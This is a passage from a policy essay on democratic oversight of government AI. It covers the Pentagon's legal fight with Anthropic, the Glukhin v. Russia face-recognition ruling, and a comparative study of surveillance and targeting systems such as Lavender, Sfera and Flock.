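The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring all business between Anthropic and contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation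 Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Whether a company should be a check

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut his budget, whereas Amodei is unelected. If every supplier set its own conditions, soldiers would have to work under several companies' rules at once. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement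 for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, adds that the military can't make plans that depend on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for barring Anthropic from unrelated business with other firms. Anthropic never disputed the first point. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and an earlier injunction by Lin (2026) left the department free to do so.

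The argument also assumes that elected officials have already decided what is lawful. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. The Section 215 surveillance programme showed that government lawyers can decide in secret what counts as lawful. Where Congress has said nothing, a contract that allows all lawful uses leaves most of the decision to the executive.

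Even so, Anthropic's terms were a weak substitute for a law. The company could not see whether the department was keeping to them and had no technical means of enforcing them. Its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. A company can also change its terms when its owners or finances change. The department also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

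Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public, and the lawsuits brought out emails and memos that the department would not otherwise have released. But if the appeals court's ruling stands, other companies will have less reason to follow Anthropic's example. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The case shows both democratic failure and democratic restraint. One court found that an American administration had punished a company for its views, but the company was able to sue the defence ministry and win part of its case. A Chinese supplier that refused the People's Liberation Army on principle would have no comparable court to turn to.

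### When a state ignores the court

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 280 euros) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

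In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin said that officers had told him face-recognition cameras had identified him. Russia neither confirmed nor denied it, and its law did not require police to keep a record of such searches. The court accepted his account because nothing else explained how police had found him so fast. If the court had insisted on records, the state could have defeated the complaint by keeping none. The judges said that face recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live use needs the strongest justification, but they did not forbid the technology altogether.

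By then the court could not make Russia comply. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after the expulsion. The court could still hear the case because the arrest happened before that. The ruling matters mainly as a precedent for the council's 46 remaining members, which include Britain and Hungary.

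Sania and colleagues describe how Moscow used Sfera, the metro's face-recognition system. It was introduced with a promise of easier payment, but by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of big holidays, before any protest had taken place. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services.

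South Wales Police also lost in court over face recognition, and it changed its rules. This comparison covers only two cases, but it shows that a court can change the rules for police use of face recognition when the executive obeys its ruling, even if police keep using the technology.

### Authoritarian practices in democracies

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems at ten stages, from the original idea to current use, and found that all of them had features that make AI useful for repression. They had expected these features to differ strongly between regimes.

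| System | Operator and use | Problem | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | US police and private customers, number plates | Vague reasons for searches | Expanding |
| Face-recognition vans | British police, suspects | Wide discretion for officers | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Scrapped |
| Lavender | Israeli army, targets in Gaza | Hasty human checks | Reportedly out of use |
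| IJOP | Chinese police, Uyghurs in Xinjiang | Arbitrary signs of criminality | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, payment and policing | Exemption from biometric law | Expanding |

Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets, is the most troubling of the systems that democracies built. The army says that analysts verify each target. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mostly checking that the target was male, although about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. At that pace, one analyst could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, about 100 of them mistaken. The people at risk could not vote in Israeli elections, which removes one of the main reasons a democracy has to be careful.

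The Xinjiang system, by contrast, used advanced cameras but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain, so a state evidently doesn't need frontier AI for mass repression.

Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type is not decisive and that choices about design and use also matter. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that democracies also build systems with features that enable repression. They chose six systems that had enough public documentation in English, so they can't say how common such features are in either kind of regime. They also left features that restrain repression for later work, so the study omits most of what oversight is supposed to do.

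The systems' later history suggests that regime type still matters. The only confirmed shutdown was in Amsterdam, where the city tested SlimmeCheck for bias, published the results and abandoned it. But the city wanted to know whether the system was fair, and it was not facing a war or protests. The American and British police systems kept growing despite criticism.

### Whether oversight slows democracies down

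Some officials fear that courts, auditors and cautious suppliers will cause democracies to fall behind autocracies. The American military's experience gives this fear limited support. Anthropic waited 18 months for its top-secret clearance, while many Chinese military tenders for AI set deadlines of three to six months, but these periods cover different tasks. The clearance process checked whether the company could be trusted with secrets, which autocracies also need to do, and the Chinese deadlines were for delivering small projects.

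Oversight did not stop American agencies from using Claude in 2024, well before the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek showed up in tenders. The Pentagon later cut off its own access to a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities" by ordering its removal within 180 days. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage military purchases during a war.

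Oversight doesn't seem to have delayed police much either. Flock's network and Britain's vans spread faster than the rules for them, and in Feldstein's 2019 count, liberal democracies were the most likely to have surveillance AI. The EU's ban on live face recognition and Amsterdam's decision on SlimmeCheck did stop some uses of AI, but oversight is meant to stop harmful uses, so it would be odd to count them only as lost time.

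This evidence omits projects that officials never proposed because they expected objections, so the true delay could be larger. Researchers could measure it by comparing American cities that require a city council vote before police can buy surveillance technology with cities that let the police decide. They could track how long the same product takes to enter regular use in each group, and how often police later withdraw it.
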